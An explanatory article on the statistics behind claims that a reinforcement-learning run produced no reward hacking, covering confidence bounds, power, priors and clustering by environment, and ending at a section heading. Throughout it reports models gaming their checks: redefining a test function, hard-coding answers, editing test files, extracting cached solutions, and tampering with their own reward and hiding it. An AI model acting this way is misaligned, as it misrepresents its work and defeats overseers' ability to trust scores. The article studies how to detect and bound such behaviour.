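# Statistical power behind claims that a training run produced no reward hacking

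## What a claim of no reward hacking asserts

Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring instead of doing the task as intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models rely on this method to teach programming and other multi-step work. NIST, the US government's standards institute, wrote in 2025 that these developers had begun to encounter reward hacking and to describe their efforts to detect and prevent it.

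Some developers and researchers claim that they found no reward hacking in a training run, or that hacking stayed below some rate. The value of such a claim depends on how many attempts they examined, how they chose them and how reliably they recognised a hack. It also depends on what the claim asserts, because the same sentence can have several meanings that need different evidence.

### A model that rewrites its own test

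A training run is one continuous period of reinforcement learning that turns a starting model into a trained one. Its tasks come from environments, each consisting of a task set-up, tools and a scoring rule. The run draws many episodes from each environment. An episode is one attempt by the model at one task, and a transcript is the written record of an episode.

In one environment from *SimHack* (2026), the model writes code to solve programming puzzles of medium and high difficulty, each with a set of checks, typically dozens, on the code's output. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points. It earns 3 more if it passes either the full set of checks or a weaker check, in which the environment calls a function named `run_tests()`. The flaw is that the model can define `run_tests()` in its answer, and the environment will then run the model's version. Adding a `run_tests()` that checks nothing therefore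 raises the score of a wrong solution from 0.5 to 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution earns.

Before training, a model rarely writes such a function. But the puzzles are hard and most honest attempts fail, so the rare episode in which the model rewrites the test earns more reward than most others. The algorithm then makes such episodes more likely, and the next batch contains more of them. In this kind of setup, a four-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, discovered the trick after about 80 to 100 training steps, although its prompts never pointed out the flaw.

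### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose that a run of this sort lasts 200 steps with 256 episodes in each, or 51,200 episodes in all, and that the developer afterwards writes "we found no reward hacking". The developer could mean any of the following:

- (A) No episode of this run contained a hack.
- (B) The hack rate in the run, that is, the share of its episodes that contain a hack, was below some stated value.
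- (C) The trained model will rarely hack on new tasks.
- (D) This run was no worse than a clean comparison run, for instance one in which the developer had closed the loophole.

Claim A is about a finite set of transcripts, and the way to test it is to search them. One confirmed hack refutes it. Finding no hacks establishes it only if the search covers all 51,200 transcripts and the detector misses no hacks. A detector is whatever labels a transcript as a hack, and can be a rule, a model acting as judge, or a human reader.

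Claim B is easier to support than claim A, because a random sample of transcripts is enough to estimate a rate, but it is also weaker. If the stated value is 0.1%, claim B allows 51 hacks, and if all 51 occur in the final step, they make up a fifth of that step's episodes. The trained model is the product of all the updates but behaves most like the model of the last steps, so it can hack often even if the average rate over the run is low.

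A rate also needs a stated denominator. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes the training of software agents on a mixture of tasks, reports an early run in which the model dug reference solutions out of leftover files and caches. It did so in 12.33% of all episodes from one environment, and in 42.84% of the episodes from that environment that earned a positive reward. Both figures describe the same behaviour in the same run. The first answers the question of how often the model hacked, while the second is closer to what the training reinforced. (Together they imply that at most about 29% of the episodes earned a positive reward.)

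Claim C is about tasks that the run did not contain, so the run's own transcripts cannot settle it. Researchers instead test the trained model on tasks made for the purpose. A canary set consists of test tasks with a planted, monitored loophole, or with no honest solution, so that cheating can be detected. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks and uses software to flag any use of them, without a judge. A red-team set consists of prompts or tasks built to provoke the bad behaviour. Either set supports claim C only for tasks that resemble the ones in it, and results can differ a good deal between kinds of task. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a model to follow a written set of rules, one of which forbade gaming an evaluation. Before any further training, the model hacked less than the original on short written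 tasks with an exploitable grading rule, but about as often on software tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions.

Claim D compares two hack rates, and neither has to be zero. If the detector flags 2% of episodes in both the run under study and the clean run, claim D may well hold, and the flags may all be false positives. But the comparison is reliable only if the clean run is free of hacking. If an undiscovered loophole were exploited equally in both runs, the rates would match despite the hacking.

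### When the run and the trained model come apart

Claim A can be true while claim C is false, most simply when no loophole was reachable in training. If a developer fixes the `run_tests()` flaw before the run begins and the environments have no other flaws, the developer will find no successful hacks. Such training gives the model no practice at hacking, but also no reason to avoid it.

New tasks may well offer opportunities for reward hacking. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal. Three leading models, explicitly told to look for exploits, hacked 409 of them (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of 89 tasks had a confirmed exploit. These figures measure how many tasks a model can exploit when it tries, and they provide little evidence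 of how often a model would do so unprompted. But they make it likely that a model from a training run with no reward hacking will eventually encounter a loophole.

Training may also strengthen a model's tendency to hack even when the training data contains no hacks. Azarbal showed this in *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, though with supervised training on fixed examples rather than reinforcement learning. Azarbal generated solutions under a prompt that encouraged hacking, kept only those that did not hack, and trained a model on them without that prompt. The final set had just 146 examples, few enough for Azarbal to read many of them and remove two or three hacks that an AI judge had missed. GPT-4o still hacked more after training. A likely reason is the reasoning that preceded the honest answers, half of which mentioned a test case and 32% of which stated an intention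 to pass the tests. Two other models, which hacked at high rates before the same training, hacked less after it, so the effect depends on the model's starting point.

Claim A can also be false while claim C is true. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solve arithmetic puzzles, and in one experiment the training prompt told them they could override the function that verifies the answer. Two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, did so in nearly 100% of episodes, so claim A was false. When the researchers deleted the sentence about the loophole and tested the trained models again, hacking almost disappeared, so claim C held for prompts without that sentence. It might not hold for a task whose description explains how its checker works, since that is roughly what the models saw in training.

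### Failing to find and showing absence

Statisticians have a vocabulary for the ways in which a search can go wrong. A null hypothesis is the default assumption that a study tries to refute, usually that nothing is going on: for example, that a run with a suspected loophole has the same hack rate as a clean one. A false alarm occurs when the study rejects this assumption although it is true, and by convention researchers hold the chance of that to 5%. A miss occurs when the assumption is false and the study fails to reject it. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. Without a stated size the word has no definite meaning, because any study has high power against a large enough effect. (A detector can also raise a false alarm or miss a hack in a single transcript. The probability that it flags a real hack is its sensitivity.)

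If 51 of the 51,200 episodes in the same run contain a hack, the rate is about 0.1%. A reader who recognises every hack and checks 100 random transcripts has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing none and truthfully reporting that they found nothing. The search therefore has only about 10% power against a rate of 0.1%. The report provides almost no information about whether the run contained hacks, since a run without any would produce the same report only slightly more often. If the reader checked 5,000 transcripts instead, the chance of missing every hack would be below 1%, and the same report would be strong evidence against a rate that high.

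Comparisons between groups have the same problem. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether a written policy and a tool for reporting faulty tests would reduce hacking by coding agents, with 45 episodes for each model in each condition. Gomez calculated that this sample size gives 80% power to detect a change of 14 percentage points from a starting rate of 15%, or 22 points from a starting rate of 30%. A model whose true rate fell from 15% to 5% would usually have shown no significant change. Gomez therefore treats a difference for a single model as significant only if it exceeds those thresholds.

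The standard statement of the problem is a short note in the *BMJ*, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, in which Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it had merely failed to reach significance. In one of their examples, a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding enrolled 100 patients although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments really differed by the amount that its investigators considered worthwhile. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval allowed for a difference in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. In another example, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had shown a significant effect, yet the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. When someone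 reports no evidence of an effect, Altman and Bland advise asking first whether there is any information at all, and then how large an effect the data leave open.

The textbook section *Limitations* applies the same point to AI evaluations, which can confirm that a model shows some behaviour but cannot conclusively prove that the behaviour is absent. This is true of claim C, because the supply of possible new tasks is endless. Claim A can in principle be proved, because a run produces a finite number of transcripts. To test claim B, the developer can take as the null hypothesis that the hack rate was at least, say, 0.1%. If a large enough sample of transcripts contains no hacks, the developer can reject that hypothesis and state how strong the evidence is. Such calculations are not standard practice in AI research. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a review of 445 articles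 on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What counts as a hack

All of these claims depend on the definition of "hack", which can change the count more than any refinement of the statistics. NIST defines cheating on evaluations by the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. This definition still doesn't specify which acts count.

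*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) sorts hacks into six categories, including tampering, in which the agent edits the scoring code or its surroundings, and special-casing, in which it writes code that returns the expected answers to known checks without solving the general problem. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) distinguishes interference with the test environment from a subtler failure in reasoning tasks, where the model produces answers that satisfy the checker without doing the intended reasoning. When the grader is a model that scores prose, exploiting it can look quite unlike a software exploit. *HARVE* (2026) gives examples from legal writing, including invented cases and statutes, empty Latin maxims, and genuine citations that do not support the argument.

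Gomez's experiment shows how much the count of hacks can depend on the definition. Gomez defined hacks by the act, so any change to the test files counted, even if the submitted solution was correct. The agents made 95 such changes across the four main conditions. In 70 of these episodes the solution was correct, and in only 10 did an altered test let a wrong solution through. The other 15 were failures that the scoring caught or cases that Gomez could not decide. The problems had defective tests by design, so an agent with a valid solution had a motive to alter them.

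Without any intervention, Gomez counted 85 hacks in 360 episodes (23.6%), consisting of 50 hard-coded answers and 35 changes to test files. Only 2 of the 35 changes demonstrably won credit for a wrong solution, and counting just those 2 along with the hard-coded answers lowers the rate to 14.4%. Gomez preferred to define hacks by the act, counting every test-file change, because this definition is unambiguous, can be fixed before the analysis, and matches a policy that forbids editing tests whatever the result. The broader count suits a claim about how a model behaves, while the narrower one is more relevant to whether the model earned its scores.

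Pooling different kinds of hack into one rate also hides differences between them. When Gomez gave the agents a written policy against hacking, hard-coded answers fell from 50 to 12, or by 76%, and changes to test files fell from 35 to 23, or by 34%. The pooled count fell by 59%, which describes neither change. The kinds also call for different detectors. A program can establish that a test file has changed by comparing it with the original, but recognising a hard-coded answer requires reading the code, and recognising a padded legal citation requires judging its content. A zero for tampering can therefore be close to certain while a zero for playing to the grader means very little, so test tampering, hard-coded answers and playing to a grader each need a separate count.

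Even when the kinds are kept apart, a claim of no reward hacking depends on how bad an act must be before it counts. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents repair failing online services, gives each attempt a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.3 or more marks an attempted hack, which can be as slight as probing for solution files. A score of 0.85 or more marks an exploit, which counts as successful if the attempt also earned the reward. Four AI judges scored the same 2,272 attempts. Claude Opus 5 flagged 15.0% of them at any level, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68.3%. Claude Opus 5 classed 0.0% as exploits, and GPT-6 Astra classed 3.2%. The benchmark provides no evidence of which judge is more accurate, so the same transcripts would support either a report of no exploits or a report of suspicious behaviour in about two thirds of attempts.

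## What zero observed hacks can and cannot prove

Finding no hacks in a sample does not prove that the hack rate is zero, but it lets us calculate how high the rate could plausibly be.

### The upper bound from a clean sample

Suppose a reader draws n transcripts at random, recognises every hack and finds none. If the hack rate is p, each transcript has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which it has shrunk to 5%:

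(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean transcripts, the 95% upper bound on the hack rate is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of 300-transcript samples would be clean. The probability that the rate is below 0.99% need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely high rates seemed before anyone looked at the transcripts.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 *JAMA* article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons, who were still claiming zero deaths or complications in their series of operations,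 of the rule and recommended it for samples above 30. The shortcut is cautious because it overstates the bound, giving 10% instead of the exact 9.5% at n = 30, and 30% instead of 25.9% at n = 10. For 99% confidence, the bound is roughly 4.6/n.

Solving the equation for n instead gives the number of clean trials a developer needs for a chosen bound. A trial is one independent episode, from either the training run or a later test.

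| 95% upper bound | Trials needed if none is a hack | Trials needed if exactly one is a hack |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials, so a few hundred transcripts with no observed hacks can support a claim that the hack rate is below about 1%, but not a much stronger one. These figures also hold only if the trials are independent and whoever reads the transcripts misses no hacks. Otherwise, the real bound is higher.

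The formula assumes that the run has infinitely many episodes. This makes little difference when the sample is a small part of the run, but for larger samples the formula's upper bound on the number of hacks is too high. Suppose the reader checks half of the 51,200 transcripts in the run described earlier and finds no hack. If the run contained five hacks, the chance that all five were in the unread half would be about 3% (0.5^5), and for four hacks it would be about 6%. The reader can therefore rule out five or more hacks at 95% confidence, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of six.

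### When the sample contains a hack

The interval in most introductory textbooks is the observed share plus or minus about two standard errors. With zero hacks the standard error is also zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, which would mean complete certainty. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, describes the usual alternative, the Clopper-Pearson interval of 1934. Its upper limit after X hacks in n trials is the rate p at which the chance of seeing X hacks or fewer is exactly 5%:

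Σ (from k = 0 to X) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n. With X = 0 the sum has one term, (1 − p)^n, so the zero-event bound is a special case. For other counts there is no simple formula, but standard statistical software computes the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters X + 1 and n − X. One hack in 300 episodes gives an upper bound of 1.57%, compared with 0.99% for none.

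A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for error at each end instead of 5% at one end. This raises the zero-event upper bound from about 3/n to about 3.7/n. For 300 clean transcripts, the bound is 0.99% with a one-sided interval and 1.22% with a two-sided one, so a report should state which it uses.

The Clopper-Pearson method is called exact because its 95% interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The interval is often wider than it needs to be. Thulin calculates that the two-sided version is on average wider than three popular approximate intervals by about 1/n, or a third of a percentage point at n = 300. The extra width seems acceptable for a safety claim, since the approximate methods can overstate the evidence at some rates.

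The last column of the table applies only if the developer fixes the sample size in advance or uses a method designed for repeated looks at the data. A developer who plans 299 trials but runs 174 more after seeing one hack, for a total of 473, has two chances to pass. If the true rate is 1%, the probability of certifying it as below 1% is then 7.6% instead of 5%, with 5.0% from a clean first batch and 2.6% from one hack followed by a clean second batch.

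### Bounding one rate and comparing two

A developer may want to show something else, for example that a patch to an environment halved the hack rate from 1% to 0.5%. This takes far more trials. The usual approximation for the number per arm, meaning in each of the two groups, is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two z values come from the normal distribution. A 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test gives z_α = 1.645, and 80% power gives z_β = 0.842. With these values, distinguishing a rate of 1% from a rate of 0.5% requires 3,679 trials per arm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure. A two-sided test requires about 4,670 per arm.

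The reason is that both counts now vary by chance. With 3,679 trials in each arm, a developer would expect about 37 hacks before the patch and 18 after it. The difference of 18 has a standard deviation of about 7.4, so it is typically about two and a half standard deviations from zero, just enough to reach significance four times out of five. With 299 trials per arm, the expected counts would be 3 and 1.5, too close to distinguish reliably from chance. For rare hacks, detecting a halving from rate p takes about 37/p trials in each arm, while bounding a single rate at p takes 3/p trials with no hacks. Across both arms, the comparison therefore takes about 25 times as many trials.

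Kaur applies both standards to existing test sets for harmful outputs, which take the place of hacks in the calculation. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, has only 22.6% power to detect a drop in the harmful-output rate from 1% to 0.5%, so it is too small to compare two models at those rates. It can still support a useful claim about one model, because if that model produces no harmful output on any of the 520 requests, the upper bound on its rate is 0.57%.

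### How far a clean result should shift belief

Bounds and power calculations both depend on conventional thresholds such as 95%. Kaur takes a different route and calculates how much a clean result should shift a reader's belief between two named rates. One is an elevated rate p and the other an acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate:

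Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

The odds of the elevated rate after the test equal its prior odds multiplied by Λ. With 520 clean trials and an elevated rate of 1% compared with 0.5%, Λ is 0.073, so the odds fall by a factor of 14. With an elevated rate of 0.1% compared with 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, so the odds fall by only 23%.

Lowering the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 clean trials when the elevated rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. These numbers are higher than those in the table because the competing hypothesis is half the elevated rate rather than zero. A clean sample of 299 trials lowers the odds of a 1% rate by a factor of 20 against a rate of zero, but only by a factor of 4.5 against a rate of 0.5%. An upper bound of 1% is therefore not proof that the rate is much lower.

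If a tester can afford at most N trials and wants Λ to fall to some target τ, there is a lowest elevated rate for which this is possible:

p_min ≈ ln(1/τ) / [N(1 − r)]

With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and the modest target of halving the odds, this boundary rate is about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, no clean test set within the budget can provide the required evidence, and developers should rely on other kinds of evidence.

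The boundary depends heavily on the number of trials, and the figure of 100,000 is an assumption. *SimHack* includes 325 training runs of small models on short puzzles, with more than 19.3 million episodes, which took around 9,000 GPU-hours. If there were 19.3 million independent trials, the boundary would move to about one in 14 million. For an agent task that runs for hours, even 100,000 trials may be impractical.

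Kaur's main target is the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If a harm occurs in 1% of trials, 520 trials should produce about five cases, and their absence is informative. To compare this evidence with that from a single failure, Kaur calculates a crossing rate, at which a clean result and one observed failure shift the odds equally far. It is approximately

p_cross ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

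For 520 trials and r = 0.5, a clean result and a single failure change the odds by the same factor when the elevated rate is 0.133%. At an elevated rate of 0.2%, a clean result lowers the odds by a factor of 1.7 and a single failure raises them by a factor of 1.2. At 0.01%, a clean result barely lowers the odds, while a single failure nearly doubles them.

Above twice the crossing rate, one failure in 520 trials lowers the odds of the elevated rate, just as a clean result does. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, the expected counts are 5.2 and 2.6, so a count of one fits the lower rate better. Kaur's statement that a clean result at 1% carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure therefore compares two results that both favor the lower rate. In this example, a clean result outweighs a failure that favors the elevated rate only when that rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%.

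The theory also covers tests in which people or programs actively try to provoke the bad behaviour. Here p and rp are the chances that the whole procedure succeeds against an unsafe model and an acceptable one, respectively. If those chances are 90% and 10%, one failed attempt lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If they are 90% and 85%, it lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Because these chances apply to the whole procedure, an expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last answer has carried out one trial.

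Kaur assumes that the trials are approximately independent and that the scoring rule is fixed. The harm rates are also assumed, based on published estimates that Kaur describes as sparse. For the results to support a claim, the test must resemble the setting that the claim is about. The formulas are most useful for planning, because they show what a clean result from a test of a given size could support.

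### The part played by prior belief

Kaur's target τ depends on the prior odds and on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, Λ must fall to 0.01. That takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If the regulator instead starts at odds of one to nine that the rate is elevated, only 478 trials are needed at 1%.

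A natural prior for reward hacking gives some weight to a rate of exactly zero, since an environment may have no reachable loophole. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance of a loophole that the model exploits in 0.1% of episodes, and a 50% chance of none. After 520 clean episodes, the probability of the loophole is still 37%, and after 2,995 it is 4.8%. If the developer starts at 90%, perhaps because earlier runs in similar environments all ended in hacking, the probability after 2,995 clean episodes is still 31%, and it takes about 5,140 to bring it below 5%. The same sample therefore justifies different conclusions about a well-tested environment and a new one.

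A fuller Bayesian analysis allows for every possible rate. It starts from a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, which is roughly like having already seen *a* hacks in *a* + *b* episodes. After *n* clean episodes, *b* becomes *b* + *n*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) applies this to an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new agent has reacted. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's reaction rate, twelve times the old agent's known risk.

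A uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives almost the same bound of 1.8%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "noninformative" choice, gives about 1.1%, and more extreme versions give bounds arbitrarily close to zero. The choice between supposedly neutral priors therefore matters a good deal when the data contain no events. Winkler and colleagues consider all of these priors unrealistic here, because each assigns half its probability to rates above 50%. They prefer a prior that uses what is known, with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%, which lowers the bound to 0.11%.

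A developer could do the same with hack rates from earlier runs. The danger is that the result may then depend more on the prior than on the new data. In the medical example, the prior lowered the bound by a factor of 16 with no additional patients. A published claim should therefore give the count and the ordinary confidence bound alongside any Bayesian figure, so that readers with other priors can draw their own conclusions.

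Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. A screening test for a disorder that affected about one baby in 250,000 had given about 13,000 correct negatives before its first positive, which was for the newborn daughter of one of the researchers. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound on the test's false-alarm rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. Similarly, if a hack detector with no previous false alarms flags a transcript, someone who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate will be too ready to dismiss the flag.

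### Rare tampering in a 2024 experiment

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) provides real counts for these calculations. Researchers trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model access to a version of its own training code, a situation it had not been trained on. The model changed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid the change. A control model, trained only to be helpful, never tried to change its reward in 100,000 trials.

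The 45 cases of tampering correspond to a rate of 0.137%, with a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.10% to 0.18%. The seven cases with covered tracks correspond to a rate of 0.021%, with an interval from 0.009% to 0.044%, so even with 32,768 trials the upper bound is about five times the lower bound. With only 500 trials, there would have been an even chance of seeing no tampering. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case required 2,180 trials for any tampering and about 14,000 for tampering with covered tracks.

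The control model did not tamper in any of its 100,000 trials, which puts an upper bound of 0.003% on its tampering rate, far below the trained model's 0.137%. If the two models had the same rate, the chance that all 45 cases of tampering would come from the trained model would be about one in 10^27. If the researchers had stopped after 2,000 clean control trials, the upper bound would have been 0.15%, and they could not have ruled out that the control model tampered as often as the trained one.

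The intervals assume that all 45 edits were tampering, but some look like confused attempts to repair a reward file that always returned the same low score. If only half were real tampering, the rate would be about 0.07%, still well above the control's bound. All the trials also used one artificial set-up, so the narrow intervals apply only to that set-up.

### Which rate a developer must rule out

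A hack rate of 0.137% might be negligible for a model in ordinary use, but it may matter in training, because a hack that earns reward becomes more likely in later episodes. This suggests choosing the threshold by the length of the run. If the run has N episodes and the starting model hacks at a rate of 1/N, the expected number of hacks is one, and the chance of at least one is 63%. If a single rewarded hack were enough to make hacking grow, a developer would need to show that the starting rate was below about 1/N. The difference between starting rates of 0.01% and 0.02% would then hardly matter in a long training run, since both would lead to frequent hacking.

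By the rule of three, bounding the rate of hacks at 1/N takes 3N trials with no hacks observed. For a run of ten million episodes, that means about thirty million trials, three times the length of the run. A developer with the resources for this could more easily search all ten million transcripts as the run produced them. Taken literally, the argument means that sampling alone cannot certify a long run in advance.

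But one hack is probably not enough. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Another language model judged the answers and sometimes accepted worthless ones, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Because the starting model almost never produced such answers, the researchers added them to its earlier fine-tuning data at controlled rates. Each run had 300 steps of 256 responses, or 76,800 in total. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited once the share of responses that fit it, were wrong and were accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

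Before that point, responses using each exploited pattern in the main runs had already earned between 234 and 804 rewards. In a run without the added patterns, the model produced only five such responses in 76,800, and no exploitation followed. The best predictor of which pattern would become dominant was the expected number of rewarded hacks per step at the start, which Lyu and colleagues call exposure. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off. An exposure of 1.92 corresponds to 0.75% of responses, nearly 600 times the 1/N threshold for a run of 76,800 responses.

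The experiment still supports the general form of the argument. Patterns with half the exposure took about twice as long to take off, which is what we would expect if exploitation required a roughly fixed number of rewards, K. The critical starting rate is then about K/N instead of 1/N, and the number of clean trials needed falls from 3N to 3N/K. With K between 234 and 804, a run of ten million episodes needs 37,000 to 128,000 clean trials, and the run of 51,200 episodes needs about 190 to 660.

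These numbers are only a rough guide, since they are extrapolated from one small model and short runs to a run 130 times as long. K probably also varies with the task. The algorithm in this experiment compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a hard problem, a successful hack may be the only rewarded answer in its group and so be strongly reinforced. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted hack had about 2.6 times the effect it had on easy ones. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not lead to exploitation. A hack rate averaged over easy and hard tasks can therefore hide hacks on the hard tasks, where they matter most.

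A hack's low starting rate is also less reassuring when another hack takes over first. In three of the six runs with only two added patterns, one pattern took over and the other later replaced it. The replacements had starting exposures between 0.89 and 1.46, lower than those of any pattern that took off in the main runs. The judge accepted the replacements more often than the patterns they displaced.

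Other experiments give further reasons not to rely on a single threshold. Across the runs in *SimHack*, hacking did not always become dominant sooner when the initial hack rate was higher, and some models that rarely hacked at first amplified the exploit quickly. Presenting the same tasks in a different order could nearly double the time before hacking became dominant. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two settings in which a model did not discover a bias in its judge within the normal training time. The proposed explanation is that the behaviour the judge favoured was too rare, and that a much longer run might have found it. Nobody has yet tested this by extending the runs, but it fits the idea that a starting rate that is safe in a short run can be unsafe in a longer one.

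Even the weaker threshold is hard to meet. The 2024 control model's 100,000 clean trials put an upper bound of 0.003% on its tampering rate. At that rate, a run of ten million episodes could still include 300 tampering episodes before any reinforcement, which is within the range of 234 to 804 rewards that preceded exploitation in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues.

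## Why episodes from the same environment count for less

The 2024 control model's 100,000 clean trials provide little evidence about any set-up other than the one they used. Samples of training transcripts have a milder form of this problem. A loophole is usually a flaw in an environment, such as a scoring script that the model can overwrite or files that contain the answers. If the model can exploit the loophole in one episode, it can do so in other episodes from the same environment, so hacks cluster in a few environments. The bounds so far treat every episode as an independent draw, which overstates how much evidence clean episodes provide about environments outside the sample.

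How much shared environments weaken the evidence depends on the sampling and the claim. If a run has only twenty environments of equal size, and the developer checks the same number of random transcripts from each, the ordinary zero-event bound is valid for the hack rate in that run because the sample covers every environment. The bound may not hold if the developer samples twenty environments out of thousands, or makes a claim about tasks given to the model after training.

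### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. For a sample with m episodes from each environment, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between two episodes from the same environment. It is 0 if the environment makes no difference to hacking, and 1 if the episodes in each environment are all hacks or all clean. The formula follows from the variance of a sum, which includes a term for every correlated pair. Each episode shares its environment with m − 1 others, and each of these adds ρ times the variance of a single episode. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent episodes that would provide the same information.

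With 25 episodes per environment and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so 500 episodes from twenty environments are worth about 147 independent ones. If the developer checks 1,000 episodes per environment instead, the design effect rises to 100.9, and all 20,000 episodes are worth only 198. The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of environments divided by the correlation, which is 200 here.

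If only a small share of environments has a loophole for reward hacking, and the model exploits it in a share h of the episodes there, then ρ is approximately h. A correlation of 0.1 therefore means that the model hacks in about a tenth of the episodes where it can. Training tends to raise this share. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, found that OpenAI's o3 hacked almost every time on a task that asked it to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, and a small replication, *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, found hacks in all ten attempts. At such rates ρ is close to 1, so a second episode from the same environment adds almost no information.

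### Why a smaller n is not enough

The zero-event bound depends on the probability that every episode is clean, which in turn depends on how hack rates are distributed across environments. ρ captures only part of that distribution, and the design effect describes the variance of an average. Putting the effective sample size into the zero-event formula may therefore give an inaccurate bound. For an effective sample size of 147 episodes, the formula gives an upper bound of 2.0%, compared with 0.6% for 500 independent episodes.

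A hierarchical model describes the two stages separately. Each environment has its own hack rate, drawn from some distribution, and each of its episodes is a hack with that probability. If the distribution is a beta distribution, the result is the beta-binomial model. The probability that an environment produces m clean episodes is then

P(no hacks) = Π (from j = 0 to m − 1) (b + j) / (a + b + j)

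with a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ, where p is the average hack rate. Raising this to the power of the number of environments gives the probability of a clean sample, and the upper bound is the p at which it equals 5%. An alternative is a loophole model, in which some environments have a loophole that the model exploits at a fixed rate and the rest have a hack rate of exactly zero. The table compares the bounds for twenty environments with no hacks and a correlation of 0.1.

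| Method | 25 episodes each | 1,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes independent | 0.60% | 0.015% |
| Effective sample size in the zero-event formula | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Beta-binomial model | 1.2% | 0.35% |
| Loophole model | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The reduced sample size gives a bound that is too high for 25 episodes per environment, whichever model is right, and slightly too low for 1,000 if the loophole model is right. The two models' bounds differ by a factor of more than four in the last column because the beta distribution gives many environments a tiny hack rate that 1,000 episodes would often expose, while the loophole model gives most environments a rate of zero, so running more episodes in them reveals no hacking. The loophole model seems closer to how reward hacking works, so a developer who uses a hierarchical model should let some environments have a rate of exactly zero. Hierarchical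 models can also handle unequal numbers of episodes per environment and extra levels of grouping, such as families of related environments.

A developer cannot estimate ρ from a sample without hacks, because every environment in it shows the same result. The developer has to take the value from earlier runs or report the bound for several values. Without any assumption about ρ, the upper bound is 13.9%, the same as for twenty independent episodes, because all the hacking could occur in environments where the model always hacks.

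### Environments that the sample misses

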